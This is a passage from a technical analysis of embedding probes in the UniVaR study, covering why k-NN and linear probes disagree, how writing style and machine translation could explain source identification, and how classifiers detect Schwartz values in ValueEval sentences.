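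This kind of crowding could push accuracy below chance. Guesses unrelated to the labels would average about 0.79%, so a score reliably below that requires a systematic error. On the World Values Survey questions, the k-NN probe scores 0.51% with Nomic Embed. One would most expect crowding in this embedding, because its training pulled questions towards their answers and texts towards others on the same subject. Nomic's vectors still contain information about the source, since the linear probe scores 6.19% on the same corpus, nearly eight times chance.

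This explanation is an inference, and it depends on how Cahyawijaya and colleagues split the data, which they do not report. With a grouped split, none of the neighbours could be answers to the test question. In the four-point example, if the probe trains on the two answers at topic 0, the test point (10, 0) is 10 units from X's answer and 10.05 from Y's, and 1-NN accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. These distances are so close that a little noise would bring the accuracy back to around 50%, but there would be no reason for it to fall below chance.

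A score reliably below chance would therefore suggest a random split. It is hard to tell whether 0.51% is reliably below chance without knowing the size of the test set. With 5,000 independent test answers, random guessing would have a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points, and 0.51% would be a little over two standard errors below chance. Three other k-NN scores are below chance (Nomic's 0.71% on ValuePrism, and XLM-R's 0.75% and 0.76% on the World Values Survey and ValuePrism), but they are too close to it to be much evidence of a random split.

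Differences between the corpora also give the explanation some support. Six of the seven general-purpose embeddings have their best k-NN score on PVQ-RR, the corpus on which UniVaR does worst. PVQ-RR's items are all short portraits of a person, so the questions derived from them may be fairly similar in wording. If so, the question term in the formula is smaller and the source has more influence on which embeddings are nearest. The situations in ValuePrism are much more varied. With BERT's embeddings, the linear score is about four times the k-NN score on PVQ-RR and thirteen times on ValuePrism, although the linear probe may also have benefited from more training data on ValuePrism.

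Anyone with the test data could check the explanation by counting how many of the 50 neighbours answer the same question as the test text.

### Narrow cones and dominant coordinates

Research on the geometry of embeddings suggests other possible causes. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo. The average would be zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but it was well above zero in almost every layer of all three models. The vectors therefore occupy a narrow cone around a common direction, a property known as anisotropy. In GPT-2 the average was roughly 0.6 in the middle layers and close to 1 in the last.

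Embeddings of whole texts can have the same property. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, found a median cosine similarity of 0.833 between pairs of paper embeddings and called this "fatal" for k-NN methods.

A narrow cone is not enough to explain the k-NN probe's low scores, because the probe depends only on which distances are smallest, not on how large they are. Adding the same vector $m$ to every embedding doesn't change the Euclidean distances, since $(u + m) - (v + m) = u - v$. It can change the order of the neighbours under cosine similarity, but doesn't always. If each of the four points gets a third coordinate equal to 100, all the cosines between them are about 0.995 or higher, yet every point keeps the same nearest neighbour.

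A few coordinates that vary far more than the rest could reduce nearest-neighbour accuracy more. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such coordinates in several language models by computing how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average cosine similarity between 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. In BERT's last layer, one coordinate contributed 68.6% of an average of 0.370. In RoBERTa's, where the average was 0.745, one coordinate contributed 66.3% and another 26.2%.

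A coordinate with a large but constant value can be harmless because, as Timkey and van Schijndel point out, it mainly raises all similarities together. They therefore removed the top coordinate and checked how well the new similarities predicted the old ones. In BERT's last layer, the new similarities explained only 21% of the variance in the old ones. In RoBERTa's, they explained 57%, or 30% when the researchers removed three coordinates. In many layers, the dominant coordinates had unusual values for full stops and for the first token of the input, which suggests that these coordinates have little to do with meaning.

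Whether this helps to explain BERT's k-NN score depends on the distance used, which Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not specify. Removing the coordinate with the largest variance barely changed Euclidean distances in BERT's last layer, where the new distances explained 99% of the variance in the old ones. If the k-NN probe used Euclidean distance, a dominant coordinate is therefore unlikely to explain BERT's score. This is less clear for RoBERTa because Timkey and van Schijndel report identical results for cosine and Euclidean distance in every layer, to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

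Both studies also examined the vectors of individual tokens, whereas the UniVaR test requires one vector per text. Averaging over tokens keeps their common direction and cancels some of their differences, so the cone may well be narrower for whole texts. The effect of averaging on the dominant coordinates is harder to predict.

Comparing the encoders also suggests that the cone is not the main cause. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a study of bias tests for word embeddings, measured the mean cosine similarity between random vectors. It was 0.997 for GPT-2, 0.386 and 0.475 for contrastively trained versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and 0.192 for GloVe. Yet GloVe's k-NN accuracy in the UniVaR test is only 2.27%. Contrastive training tends to spread vectors out, but the contrastively trained Nomic and MPNet score 1.03% and 1.40%, lower than BERT. Their low scores are easier to explain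 by topic than by the cone, because their training rewards placing texts with related content close together.

LaBSE fits this pattern less well. It also had contrastive training, and its 4.03% is the best k-NN score among the general-purpose embeddings. A speculative explanation is that LaBSE was trained to match a sentence with its exact translation, which requires the full content and not just the topic. Two different answers to the same question might then be further apart in LaBSE's space than in Nomic's.

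### What standardising and whitening change

Standardising puts all coordinates on the same scale. It subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities with human ratings of how similar two words are. Standardising improved the agreement in nearly all layers of all the models, but not in BERT's early layers. They concluded that the last layers still contain good information about word meaning, but that a few coordinates had obscured it.

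Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula

$$\tilde{h} = D^{-1/2} U^{T} (h - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean embedding and $UDU^T$ is the eigendecomposition of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by $U^T$ rotates the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated, and $D^{-1/2}$ rescales each coordinate to a variance of 1. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, a version of whitening reduced the mean cosine similarity to between 0.001 and 0.040 for all seven models tested. *Beyond coauthorship* used a related correction, which subtracts the mean, removes the direction of greatest variance and standardises the result. The median cosine similarity fell from 0.833 to −0.010.

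These numbers show that the vectors no longer share a common direction, but not that a text's neighbours are now more likely to share its label. In the four-point example, the standard deviations are 5 for topic and 0.5 for source, so standardising moves the points to (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Each point is now 2 units from both the other answer to the same question and the other answer by the same source. The 1-NN probe, which was always wrong before, now faces a tie. If topic took up two coordinates instead of one, the probe would be wrong again even after standardising, because the topics would be about 2.8 units apart and the sources only 2.

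In a real embedding, topic probably affects many directions. Whitening doesn't use the labels and gives all directions equal weight, including some that contain mostly noise. It might improve BERT's k-NN score, but not necessarily enough to bring it close to the linear probe's score.

For the linear probe, whitening makes no difference in principle. As long as no direction has zero variance, the original scores can be rewritten in terms of the whitened vector:

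$$Wh + b = (W U D^{1/2})\,\tilde{h} + (W\mu + b)$$

A linear probe can represent the same classifiers after whitening as before, with different weights. Its results can still change in practice, because the scale of the coordinates affects how quickly training finds good weights. Running both probes on standardised and whitened vectors would help identify the cause of the gap. If the k-NN score rose to match the linear score, scale would be the likely cause. Cahyawijaya and colleagues do not report this comparison.

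A large gap between a classifier and nearest neighbours does not always depend on the distance measure. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) tested embeddings from neural networks that model the forces between atoms. With one network's embeddings, a classifier based on decision trees predicted a material's crystal system with a macro F1 of 0.817, compared with 0.583 for k-NN. Switching between cosine and Euclidean distance changed the nearest-neighbour results by at most 0.007, except for one property of one network, where the difference was 0.031. The comparison is loose because decision trees are not linear and the embeddings represent materials rather than chatbot answers. Still, the study shows that a classifier can recover a property from frozen embeddings even when neighbours often do not share it.

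### What the linear probe's learned weights add

Unlike the k-NN probe, the linear probe uses the training labels to learn which coordinates matter for each source. Its 97,663 parameters (127 × 768 weights and 127 constants) let it amplify a small difference between sources and ignore much larger differences between topics.

*Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly* (2025) found a similar contrast when studying how language models reason. It used a linear probe to extract information from a model's attention patterns, where earlier researchers had used k-NN. The k-NN probe's macro F1 remained fairly low, and on harder tasks its scores differed little between the methods being compared. The paper attributes this to information collecting at the first few tokens, which makes it hard to weight all the attention entries appropriately.

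As Ethayarajh notes, probing assumes that if a simple linear model can learn to predict a property accurately from an embedding, the embedding already encodes that property. By this reasoning, BERT's linear score of 10.57%, about thirteen times chance, is good evidence that its embeddings contain information about the source. The score may understate how much, because a more flexible probe might extract more.

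The linear score does not show that the embedding space is organised by source. For example, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compared the accuracy of linear probes at each layer of image-recognition networks with clusters that an algorithm found without using the labels. The clusters revealed a layer at which broad classes of images were most distinct, before they split into finer classes. The linear probes could not show this because their accuracy barely changed from layer to layer once it had levelled off.

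A low k-NN score does not show that information about the source is missing. Cahyawijaya and colleagues point out that the general-purpose embeddings all score below 5% with k-NN, and infer that UniVaR's representations differ significantly from them. That inference is fair if it is about which texts are close together, but it would be wrong to conclude that the other embeddings contain almost no information about the source, because LaBSE reaches 11.76% with a linear probe.

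Because a linear probe can use small differences, its score is also harder to interpret. If one model often opens with the same polite phrase, this may shift its embeddings too little to affect which texts are neighbours, but a linear probe could still learn to recognise the shift. A random split might help the linear probe further, since it could learn to discount the topics of the questions it is later tested on. The same split would hurt the k-NN probe by giving it neighbours from the wrong sources. Part of the gap between the probes could therefore come from the split rather than the embeddings.

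### Why contrastive training on source labels favours k-NN

UniVaR is trained with the InfoNCE loss, which favours almost exactly the kind of embeddings on which a k-NN probe works well. The fraction inside the loss's logarithm can be read as the probability that a soft nearest-neighbour search, given one set of answers, picks its partner from the same source out of the whole batch. When the loss is low, answers from the same source therefore tend to be neighbours.

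In the four-point example, such training would pull (0, 0) towards (10, 0), which has the same source, and push it away from (0, 1). Suppose it shrinks the distance between topics from 10 to 1 and stretches the distance between sources from 1 to 10. Every point's nearest neighbour now has the same source, so 1-NN accuracy rises from 0% to 100%, while the linear probe's accuracy stays at 100%.

The real scores changed in a similar way. Training on source labels multiplied Nomic Embed's k-NN score by about 20, but its linear score by only 2.6. The rise in the linear score indicates that training made more information about the source linearly accessible. The k-NN score rose much more because training also rearranged the embedding space.

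On images, the two probes can reach similar accuracy after this kind of training. *SINCERE* (2023) compares contrastive training methods that use class labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled pictures, replacing a linear classifier with k-NN changed accuracy by less than 0.6 percentage points. The paper uses k-NN for its main evaluation because the results were this close and k-NN tests the embedding directly, without further training.

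With UniVaR's embeddings, k-NN beats the linear probe on all four corpora, by 0.96 points on ValuePrism to 2.68 on GLOBE. One plausible reason is that the linear probe has to estimate many weights and k-NN doesn't, which would fit with the lead being smallest on ValuePrism, probably the largest corpus. Answers from one source may also form several separate clusters, which k-NN handles better. However, the differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

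### A lead of 16 points or 7

LaBSE scores highest of the general-purpose embeddings with either probe, but UniVaR's lead over it depends heavily on the probe. The table gives the lead in percentage points.

| Corpus | k-NN probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 18.66 | 9.17 |
| PVQ-RR | 11.54 | 4.79 |
| GLOBE | 17.73 | 9.35 |
| ValuePrism | 17.43 | 4.35 |
| Mean | 16.34 | 6.91 |

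UniVaR's accuracy is five times LaBSE's with k-NN and 1.6 times with the linear probe. The choice of classifier also changes how the other embeddings rank. GloVe ranks second among the seven general-purpose embeddings with k-NN but sixth with the linear probe, behind BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-R and Nomic.

The k-NN lead of 16.3 points matters more to anyone who wants to use the distances between embeddings directly, for example to search for answers from similar sources or draw a map like the one in the UniVaR paper. UMAP builds such maps from nearest neighbours, so a map of BERT or LaBSE embeddings would probably group answers by question.

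UniVaR's 6.9-point lead over LaBSE on the linear probe is a better guide to how much more information about the source its embeddings contain than its k-NN lead, which also reflects that LaBSE was not trained to place answers from the same source close together. A useful further test would be to learn a linear transformation of LaBSE's frozen vectors from the 42 sources used to train UniVaR, then run the k-NN probe on the transformed vectors. If most of UniVaR's k-NN lead disappeared, its advantage would lie mainly in how it weights information that LaBSE's embeddings already contain.

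## Writing style and translation as rival explanations of the UniVaR scores

Chat models differ in how long their answers are, how they format lists, how they word refusals and how well they write a given language. Machine translation also leaves traces in the text. Any of these could contribute to UniVaR's 20% accuracy on source labels without reflecting a model's values.

### Cues in the published answers

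The sample answers that Cahyawijaya and colleagues published contain several stylistic cues. When asked whether to feed homeless people, SeaLLM in English gave a numbered list with bold headings, while ChatGPT in Indonesian gave a plain numbered list. When asked whether to save Adolf Hitler from death, ChatGPT in Chinese began with a stock refusal to support violence or premeditated harm against anyone, which hardly fits the question.

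Translation also left traces in the answers. One answer translated from Indonesian ends with advice to "strengthen the hub". "Hub" is probably the start of *hubungan*, Indonesian for "relationship". If so, the answer broke off mid-word, and the translation model NLLB kept the fragment. An answer translated from Chinese contains "If you are eligible for vaccination and, then I recommend", which a chat model would be unlikely to write in English. With enough examples, an encoder could learn which kinds of errors go with which source language.

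Some cues are hard to classify as either style or values. When asked about a vaccine in English, ChatGPT refused to give medical advice, which the researchers read as an expression of freedom of choice. The refusal could also be a stock reply that the model gives to every medical question, perhaps because OpenAI trained it to be careful about liability.

### Translation quality as a mark of the language

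Translating everything into English hides the original language only if the translations are equally good across languages, and NLLB's chrF++ scores for translation quality suggest that they are not. Of the 24 languages other than English, 19 score between 59 and 71 when NLLB translates them into English. Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Thai score between 55 and 57, and Quechua scores much lower.

Translation quality alone is not enough to identify most languages, since many have similar scores. German, French, Indonesian and Malay, for example, score within a point of one another. But quality could affect which languages look similar. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are close together on the researchers' map, and they are also three of the five languages that NLLB translates worst into English. The European group is harder to explain this way, because Spanish scores about eight points lower than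 German.

The questions may reveal the language more directly than the answers. NLLB translated each question out of English and back, and the encoder receives this round-trip version. If NLLB always translates a sentence the same way, every model's Korean answer to a question is paired with the same slightly altered English version of that question. A probe could then identify Korean from the question alone. As calculated earlier, a probe that always identified the language and guessed the model would score about 20%.

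### Identifying a model from its writing

Research on identifying models from their output suggests that such cues can be very strong. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek and collected 11,000 answers from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers per model and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

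The researchers fine-tuned the encoder instead of probing frozen embeddings. In that respect, their classifier is closer to UniVaR than to a probe on BERT. Much simpler methods also worked, with logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word pairs reaching 85.5%.

Sun and colleagues then altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier each time.

| Change to the answers | Accuracy (%) |
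|---|---|
| None | 97.1 |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9 |
| Only the formatting kept, with a placeholder for the text | 73.1 |
| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4 |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8 |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1 |

The translation result matters most here because UniVaR relies on translation to hide linguistic differences between sources. In this experiment, translating the answers lowered classifier performance by only about five percentage points. Paraphrasing them lowered it by about six, and the researchers paraphrased only the questions in UniVaR's training data.

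Sun and colleagues infer that a model's identity is partly encoded in the meaning of its answers, not just in their wording. However, differences in meaning need not be differences in values. When they had a language model compare answers from ChatGPT and Claude, it described ChatGPT as giving more background and detail and Claude as keeping to the essentials. A habit like this survives translation and is present in most of a source's answers, so UniVaR's training would reward the encoder for representing it.

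*Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) also found that translation removes little of the evidence of which model wrote a passage. A word-based classifier identified which of seven models had written a passage with 98.7% accuracy, and with 96.7% accuracy after round-trip translation. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a change of style. Sun and colleagues probably found a smaller effect of paraphrasing because they trained new classifiers on the paraphrased answers, whereas this study seems to have trained its classifier only on the originals.

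In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the UniVaR probes. They gave 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families and trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on frozen embeddings of the answers. They used a grouped split, so no test prompt appeared in the training data. The classifier identified the right model 66.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. After another model had paraphrased the answers in full, accuracy was still 57.8%. A classifier that used only length, layout, punctuation and repetition reached 52.4% on the original answers.

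Modarres and colleagues also subtracted from each embedding the average embedding of all eight models' answers to the same prompt. This raised accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8%. The improvement fits the earlier explanation of the low k-NN scores, in which differences between questions obscure differences between sources. (It isn't a practical way to identify an unknown author, since it requires answers from all the candidates.)

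Two further experiments show that a source can become recognisable for reasons that have little to do with values. Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics problems. The more strongly they applied the fine-tuning, the easier it was to tell the model's answers from the original's. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one Qwen base model separately on answers from Llama and from Gemma, and a classifier told the two resulting models apart with 98.9% accuracy. This supports the earlier suspicion that Phi-2 moved towards the Chinese reference point at least partly by picking up the style of the answers it was trained on.

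### The LIMA check

Cahyawijaya and colleagues knew that style and translation could affect their results. They first checked this with prompts not meant to elicit values, taken from LIMA, a small dataset for training chat models. One asks for a Python implementation of the KMP text-search algorithm. If UniVaR represents values and little else, the sources of answers to such prompts should be hard to identify.

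The table compares accuracy on source labels, in per cent, for the value questions and for LIMA.

| Embedding | Value questions, k-NN | Value questions, linear | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 2.27 | 5.45 | 2.64 |
| BERT | 1.78 | 10.57 | 5.18 |
| RoBERTa | 1.88 | 10.06 | 4.56 |
| XLM-R | 1.40 | 8.65 | 4.13 |
| MPNet | 1.40 | 4.73 | 2.66 |
| Nomic Embed | 1.03 | 7.11 | 4.18 |
| LaBSE | 4.03 | 11.76 | 6.58 |
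| UniVaR ($\lambda = 5$) | 20.37 | 18.67 | 2.55 |

UniVaR's accuracy falls from about 20% to 2.55%, which is still about three times chance if the labels were the same 127. The October 2024 preprint acknowledges that UniVaR is "partially affected by these artifacts" but treats the large drop as evidence that their influence is small. The wording is stronger in the passage's heading, which says UniVaR "minimally" captures factors unrelated to values, and in the conclusion, which calls it a "language- and model-invariant representation". That description is hard to reconcile with the main test, in which an embedding scores well if the language and model can be identified from it.

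The bar chart that gives the LIMA figures for the general-purpose embeddings seems to have a labelling error. Its bars for these embeddings' k-NN accuracy on the value questions appear to be in alphabetical order (BERT, GloVe, LaBSE and so on), but the labels below them follow a different order. If the LIMA bars had the same error, the 6.58% would belong to XLM-R, not LaBSE. In either case, all seven embeddings score higher on LIMA than with k-NN on the value questions.

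The LIMA bars are probably labelled correctly, because their ranking is plausible. LaBSE, BERT and RoBERTa come first, in the same order as with the linear probe on value questions, and GloVe and MPNet come last in both. The k-NN ranking on value questions is quite different, with GloVe second. The LIMA scores may therefore come from a linear probe, though the paper does not name the probe. If it was linear, the general-purpose embeddings lost between 41% and 55% of their accuracy when moving from the value questions to LIMA. UniVaR lost 86%, so its drop is exceptional with either probe.

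The comparison with Nomic Embed provides the best evidence for the researchers' interpretation. UniVaR started from Nomic's weights, and Nomic scores 4.18% on LIMA, so answers to these prompts contain usable information about their source. If training had taught UniVaR each source's general writing patterns, such as typical answer length or a common closing phrase, those patterns would have helped on LIMA too. UniVaR should then have beaten Nomic there, but it scored lower.

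But a source's writing habits can be specific to one kind of question. UniVaR's training questions mostly asked for an opinion or for advice. Answers to such questions tend to contain disclaimers, lists of pros and cons, and suggestions to consult a professional, and models may well differ in how they use these. An answer about the KMP algorithm contains few of them. An encoder that had learned only how each source gives advice would therefore score well on value questions and poorly on LIMA, as UniVaR does.

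Modarres and colleagues found large differences of this kind between tasks. They trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, this time combining embeddings with features of wording, grammar and layout. It identified the model behind 95.3% of the answers to requests for argument or advice, but only 35.9% when the task was to rewrite a given text. They attribute the low score to how little freedom rewriting allows. A model's style is probably easiest to recognise when it gives advice, which is what the value questions ask for. But values also matter in advice, so the difference between tasks is compatible with both explanations.

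Other evidence makes the advice-habit explanation somewhat less likely. Sun and colleagues tested classifiers on answers to prompts from datasets not used in training, and accuracy remained between 88% and 99%, so style can evidently carry over well from one set of prompts to another. LIMA also goes beyond programming, and some of its how-to questions leave plenty of room for personal style. However, Sun and colleagues' training prompts were much more varied than UniVaR's, so their classifiers were more likely to learn general habits. A fairer comparison would use requests for advice in which values play little part, such as how to remove a wine stain.

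### The EuroParl check

The second check concerned translationese, the traces that translation leaves in wording. The researchers took English sentences from European Parliament debates held between 2008 and 2012, some originally English and others translated from speeches in other languages. The probe had to predict each sentence's original language, rather than a source label or a value category.

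The researchers tried two input formats. In the plain format, the encoder received only the English sentence. The paraphrase format imitated UniVaR's usual question-and-answer input. The question was a request to paraphrase a machine translation of the original sentence, and the answer was the Parliament's own English version. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Embedding | Plain | Paraphrase |
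|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 12.34 | 13.75 |
| BERT | 17.22 | 26.97 |
| RoBERTa | 15.20 | 19.98 |
| XLM-R | 17.59 | 21.79 |
| MPNet | 15.33 | 26.73 |
| Nomic Embed | 16.36 | 21.66 |
| LaBSE | 14.66 | 23.95 |
| UniVaR ($\lambda = 1$) | 8.29 | 18.25 |
| UniVaR ($\lambda = 5$) | 8.43 | 17.12 |
| UniVaR ($\lambda = 20$) | 8.30 | 15.66 |
| UniVaR ($\lambda = 80$) | 8.04 | 14.64 |

In the plain format, all versions of UniVaR score lower than every other embedding, and the default version scores about half as high as Nomic. In the paraphrase format, the default version's accuracy doubles to 17.12%. GloVe, at 13.75%, scores below all four versions of UniVaR, so UniVaR has "the lowest scores compared to most baselines", as the preprint states, but not compared to all of them. On accuracy@5, UniVaR remains lowest, at 62% to 63% against GloVe's 66%. Cahyawijaya and colleagues conclude that UniVaR captures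 much less translationese than the other embeddings.

The paper does not give a chance level, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret. UniVaR's accuracy@5 in the plain format is about 58%. If the data covered nine languages with equal numbers of sentences, five random guesses would include the right language 56% of the time, and a single guess would be right 11% of the time. On that assumption, UniVaR captures almost no translationese in the plain format, but even BERT scores only about one and a half times chance. The task would then be hard for every embedding, and a low score would be less informative.

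The paraphrase format is the better guide to the UniVaR test, partly because the test also uses pairs of questions and answers, and partly because the plain format contains no machine translation. The Parliament employed professional translators, whose English is usually more natural than NLLB's. All the embeddings score higher in the paraphrase format, which suggests that machine translation leaves clearer traces of the original language. Some of the increase could come from having two versions of each sentence, and UniVaR may also benefit from a familiar format.

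Text length may matter too. The EuroParl probe gets a sentence or two, whereas chatbot answers often run to several paragraphs. Modarres and colleagues tested how well a classifier could identify which model wrote an answer, after paraphrasing the answers and removing their formatting. Accuracy rose from 22–27% with 50 words to about 50% with the whole answer. They didn't test language identification, but traces of translation probably accumulate in a similar way.

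Even in the paraphrase format, UniVaR's default version scores 4.5 points below Nomic. This is mildly surprising, because each of UniVaR's training sources used a single language, so recognising the language would have helped the encoder match answers from the same source. The result is decent evidence that UniVaR does not depend mainly on marks that translation leaves in any kind of English text. However, parliamentary speeches, like LIMA, are quite unlike UniVaR's training data, and NLLB may make different mistakes in a speech about fisheries than in a Korean chatbot's advice about friendship.

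### Habits of advice and differences in judgement

The two checks make it unlikely that UniVaR's score comes mostly from general writing style or general features of translated text. They don't show how much of the score comes from the values themselves and how much comes from features specific to answers about values, such as stock refusal phrases, the amount of detail in a recommendation, or translation errors typical of such answers.

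Independent evidence suggests that models differ in their judgements as well as their prose. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared ten language models' ratings of words on 14 scales for which human ratings exist. Numerical ratings contain no phrasing, refusals or formatting, so differences between them cannot come from writing style. Consensus among the models about the words accounted for the largest share of the variation, 32.1%. But models also differed in how they rated particular words, even after the analysis removed each model's general tendency to rate high or low. The best predictor of a model's deviations on one scale was its own deviations on the other scales.

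Ratings of single words are only an indirect measure of values, and the study does not show that UniVaR detects such differences in judgement. But its results make it less plausible that models differ only in style. Style and values are hard to separate in the UniVaR data because each source has its own style and is assumed to have its own values. Texts in which style and values vary independently, such as one model's arguments for opposing values in the same style, could distinguish the two explanations.

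## Texts labelled with value categories: ValueEval and the HiVES embedding

A probe that predicts source labels can succeed by recognising a model's writing habits. Those habits help much less when the label is a value category, because texts by many authors share each category. But a probe can still identify the category from words about the topic, and in several datasets language models chose the labels.

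### What the ValueEval annotators marked

ValueEval is a series of competitions in detecting values in text. It builds on a dataset of annotated arguments that Kiesel and colleagues published in 2022. In the 2023 competition, each text consisted of a premise, a conclusion and a stance. The 2024 competition used sentences from news articles and political manifestos, with Schwartz's 19 refined values as labels.

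*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) uses the English version of the 2024 data, which contains 74,231 sentences from 2,648 documents. Of these sentences, 14% were originally in English, and the rest were machine-translated from eight other languages.

Human annotators highlighted the shortest span that expresses a value, assigned it one or more of the 19 values, and noted whether the text presents the value as attained or constrained. In their guidelines, the sample sentence "We need to do more to protect the environment" has the label "Universalism: nature", and "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" has the label "Humility". Both values are labelled as at least partially attained.

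Like earlier researchers, Yeste and Rosso merged "attained" and "constrained" into a single yes-or-no label for each value. A sentence that welcomes a new national park and one that reports the destruction of a forest can then have the same label. A good score on these labels is therefore evidence that a model detects which values a sentence is about, but not that it detects the stance, let alone the values of the journalist who wrote it.

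### Why the scores are macro F1

About half of the sentences express no value, and the others have 1.14 labels on average, so each value is rare. Societal security, the most common, appears in 7.9% of the test sentences, and humility appears in 0.21% (about 31 sentences). A classifier that never predicted any value would have an average accuracy of about 97% across the labels.

Macro F1 gives that classifier a score of zero. A classifier that assigned all 19 values to every sentence would score slightly more. For a value that appears in a share $p$ of the sentences, its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, so

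$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Averaged over the 19 values in the test set, this comes to about 0.06, which is a useful floor for the results below.

These scores are not comparable with UniVaR's 20.37% accuracy, because the two tests use different labels, count different errors and have different baselines. In the UniVaR test, every text has one of 127 source labels. In ValueEval, a sentence can have several labels or none, the classifier makes 19 separate decisions about it, and F1 does not count correct rejections.

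### Fine-tuned encoders on 74,000 sentences

Yeste and Rosso's main classifier is DeBERTa-base, a BERT-family encoder, with a linear layer on top. They fine-tuned the whole model, so its score measures how well a model can learn the task, not how much value information its embeddings contained before fine-tuning.

| Classifier | Macro F1 on the 19 values |
|---|---|
| Every value for every sentence (calculated above) | 0.06 |
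| DeBERTa, threshold of 0.5 | 0.282 |
| DeBERTa, tuned threshold | 0.315 |
| Ensemble of DeBERTa models | 0.332 |

The best English entry in the 2024 competition scored about 0.28, so the plain DeBERTa model already matched it. Most of the later improvement came from changing the threshold. By default, a classifier assigns a value only if its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, which seldom happens for rare values. Yeste and Rosso chose a better threshold on validation data and applied it unchanged to the test set. A linear probe with rare labels would have the same problem, so a low macro F1 could result from the threshold rather than from missing information in the embedding.

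The researchers also gave DeBERTa the preceding sentences, topic features, and scores from lists of moral and emotional words. None of these raised macro F1 by more than 0.005 on average, a difference they could not distinguish from random variation between training runs. Language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether prompted or fine-tuned, scored below the DeBERTa ensemble.

Yeste and Rosso also trained DeBERTa to decide only whether a sentence expresses any value. It reached an F1 of about 0.73, and they conclude that models can reliably learn this distinction. However, this is only a small improvement over answering "yes" to every sentence, which would give an F1 of 0.67.

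### The missing frozen baseline

The closest thing to a probe in this work is a filter that feeds frozen embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small sentence encoder, into a logistic regression. The filter predicts whether a sentence expresses any value, not which one.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, applied a filter of this kind to the predictions of Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google. For each of eight groups of values, they compared the best filtered version with the best unfiltered one. The filtered version's macro F1 ranged from 0.008 lower to 0.020 higher. The filter evidently carried some usable information for a few groups, but these differences are little evidence of how accurate it was on its own.

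Neither paper's comparison includes a probe that predicts the 19 values from frozen embeddings. Such a probe would probably score below the fine-tuned DeBERTa, since it has far fewer trainable weights. If a probe on frozen BERT or LaBSE embeddings reached 0.25, most of the information that fine-tuned encoders use would already be linearly accessible, whereas a score of 0.10 would suggest that most of their performance comes from fine-tuning.

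### Whether Schwartz's higher-order groups helped

Schwartz's theory sorts the 19 values into broader groups, such as Openness to Change and Conservation. Identifying the group first might help a classifier, because groups are more common than single values. Yeste and Rosso tested this on the same sentences, again with fine-tuned encoders. They first trained classifiers for the groups, arranged in four opposing pairs.

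| Pair of groups | Best direct macro F1 | "Yes" to every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth and Self-Protection | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Social Focus and Personal Focus | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Openness to Change and Conservation | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The last column, calculated from the published label frequencies, allows a comparison with the constant answer. The improvement in F1 over that answer is smallest for Growth and Self-Protection (0.12) and largest for Self-Transcendence and Self-Enhancement (0.25). Yeste and Rosso describe Growth and Self-Protection as the easiest pair and Openness and Conservation as the hardest, but the groups in the easiest pair are much more common, which raises F1 for any classifier.

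The researchers then used the group classifiers as gates. For example, if the Conservation gate classified a sentence as outside the group, the system set all the values in that group to "no". A direct classifier with tuned thresholds did significantly better than the gated one in three of four comparisons, and there was no significant difference in the fourth. On the Growth values, the direct classifier scored 0.286 and the best gated one 0.271.

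The likely reason is that errors accumulate. If the gate detects 80% of the sentences about Conservation, the next classifier can find tradition or security only in those 80%. A gate can also inflate the validation score. When the researchers first removed sentences that seemed to contain no value, the validation score for Growth and Self-Protection rose from 0.58 to 0.77, but it covered only the sentences that passed the filter. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the filter.

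This result applies only to hard gates. Yeste and Rosso suggest, but did not test, that the groups might still help as a softer influence, for example if the classifier took the probability of each group into account. They ran each model in this study only once and advise caution about differences of less than one or two hundredths.

### Confusions between neighbouring values

A single score does not distinguish small errors from large ones. Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, where neighbouring values express compatible motives. Benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) is next to universalism (concern for all people and nature), and power is on the opposite side. Mistaking benevolence for universalism is therefore a smaller error than mistaking it for power.

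In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) examined such errors in prompted language models. They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values in Schwartz's original theory. They asked 21 models to name the value expressed in each text and give two alternatives. The main analysis leaves out one model that often gave invalid answers.

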